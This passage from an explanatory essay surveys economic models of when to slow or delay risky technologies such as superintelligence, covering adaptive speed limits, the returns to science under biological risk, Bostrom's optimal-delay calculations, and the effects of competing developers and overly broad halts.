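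This result holds only if the damage after a disaster would exceed the benefits. It can also fail in the early years, when faster growth quickly makes the new technology more useful than the old one. And it depends on people learning as they wait. Suppose they think a technology has a 50 per cent chance of being disastrous and, if it is, about a 10 per cent chance each year of being exposed as such. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is disastrous has fallen to 27 per cent, and after 30 years to 5 per cent. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

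Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies that don't bear all the damage from a new technology will adopt it too fast, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. For example, a social network may profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct this. If the government can't set taxes that precisely, it can still help by banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough. This is an economic argument for banning some uses and permitting others, much as Article 5 of the EU AI Act does, except that these bans would be temporary. The argument applies less well to a superintelligence that could cause a catastrophe before any sector had adopted it.

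### Learning by use and by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger equally fast however widely it uses the technology. But if people learn only by using it, they gain no information by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits*, a June 2026 paper by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, allows for both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides each year how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. Wider use reveals some of the technology's effects, while others become visible only with time.

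The regulator wants to maximise

E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, ℓₜ)], with ℓₜ ≥ ℓₜ₋₁

This is the expected benefit to society (V) added up over all years, with later years counting for less because β is below 1. The benefit in year t depends on the technology's scale, ℓₜ, and on how likely the technology then seems to be safe, μₜ. Under the condition on the right, scale never goes down.

An example with invented numbers shows why both kinds of learning matter. Suppose a technology has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, full use brings 10 units of benefit a year for 20 years. If it is dangerous, full use causes a loss of 1,000 units. Society can scale up at once, try the technology at 5 per cent of full scale for a year, or wait a year without using it. The trial always reveals whether the technology is dangerous, while waiting has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a danger if there is one.

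| Plan | Expected benefit if the loss is proportional to scale | Expected benefit if any use causes the full loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up at once | 140 | 140 |
| Try it at 5% of full scale | 178 | 131 |
| Wait a year | 156 | 156 |

A small trial is best when it can do only small harm, as was roughly the case with laboratory bacteria in the 1970s. If even a small trial could cause the whole disaster, as may be roughly the case with mirror bacteria, it is worse than scaling up at once, because society takes the full risk and gets little benefit that year. People who disagree about AI often disagree about which case applies to it.

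Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. Each year, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows, and makes that the maximum. The company can go slower without a penalty. It may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society does if things go well or lose less if they go badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that in their model no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's in these ways. If even an over-eager company stays below the limit, it probably has a good reason, such as keeping its options open until more evidence arrives.

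They also prove that, when the number of possible scales is limited, this is the only rule that both has that guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. Unlike a fixed threshold such as 10²⁵ operations, the limit changes with the evidence. The argument is stronger if waiting also gives people time to develop defences. But the proof shows only what kind of rule is best, not how high the limit should be, and a regulator with a poor understanding of the danger would set a poor limit.

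### If society can only slow science as a whole

Von Neumann thought that nobody could separate useful technologies from harmful ones for long. If he was right, society has to judge science as a whole. Matt Clancy, an economist then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) whether faster science would still be good if it also helped people engineer deadly viruses. He leaves out the risk from AI itself.

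In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. If there is no risk to civilisation, the benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers raise the yearly death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points. An increase of that size would mean roughly 12 million extra deaths a year, far more than in the forecasts he considers the best available.

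Those forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks. About half were experts on those risks, and the others were "superforecasters" with a good record of predicting ordinary events. The typical expert gave a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 4 per cent. They disagreed far more about extinction, where Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'.

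In one version of Clancy's model, if the experts are right, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present well-being. If the superforecasters are right, that threshold rises to very roughly 14,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their record is a reason to trust their forecasts of ordinary events, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

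### Which inputs matter most

The table below shows how much the best delay under Bostrom's formula depends on the inputs. The first row assumes a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, a death rate of 0.75 per cent, and no weight for future generations. Each of the other rows changes one of these assumptions.

| Input | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 11 years |
| Starting risk of 5 per cent | None |
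| Risk falls by 1 per cent a year | None |
| Risk falls by 50 per cent a year | 4 years |
| Future generations count for nine times as much as people now alive | 35 years |

Two people could therefore agree on all the mathematics and still disagree by decades about how long to delay. Someone who thinks the risk is small, or that researchers can't learn much until they have a more powerful system, should want little delay. Someone who values future generations should usually want a long delay, provided that waiting makes the launch safer and other dangers stay small. People can learn from experience how well safety methods work on existing systems, but not how much future people should count.

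People alive today also have different interests. In rich countries an 80-year-old has about a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year, compared with 0.07 per cent for a healthy 20-year-old. In the simple example, the older person would benefit from a year's delay only if it cut the risk by about five percentage points, while the younger one would need a cut of only about 0.07 points. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers recommend, would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

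Many arguments for precaution rest on reversibility: people can end a mistaken delay but can't undo extinction. None of these inputs fully captures that difference. The formula already counts extinction as the loss of all future years, so penalizing it further for being permanent would count the same loss twice. The stronger argument from reversibility is that waiting lets people act on better information later. The strength of that argument depends on whether they will learn anything and be willing to act on it.

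### Rivals who don't wait, and errors in sorting

The basic versions of these models have a single decision-maker who can choose a launch date and keep to it. In reality, a developer that waits may be overtaken. Suppose a company's superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched now and an 8 per cent chance if launched in a year, while a less careful rival's would have a 20 per cent chance. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival launches first during that year, the delay raises the total risk to 11.6 per cent (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 20). The delay reduces the risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below one in six.

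Bostrom considers it relatively safe for a leading company to use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he thought the leaders were only a few months ahead, much less than many of the optimal delays in his tables. A government moratorium or a treaty could last longer, but it could also push work into military projects if it exempted national security, or become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a halt, developers might make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended.

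The models also assume that people know which technology to delay. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that a halt covers the research that would lead to catastrophe, and that the halt is useless otherwise. If it delays all the benefits either way, it would have to cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points when it does cover that research, twice as much as in the simple example. A halt that is too broad might also delay the benefits of harmless AI. If it held up medical software that would have saved 8 million people a year, about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, it would have to cut the risk by a further 0.1 points to make up for those deaths.
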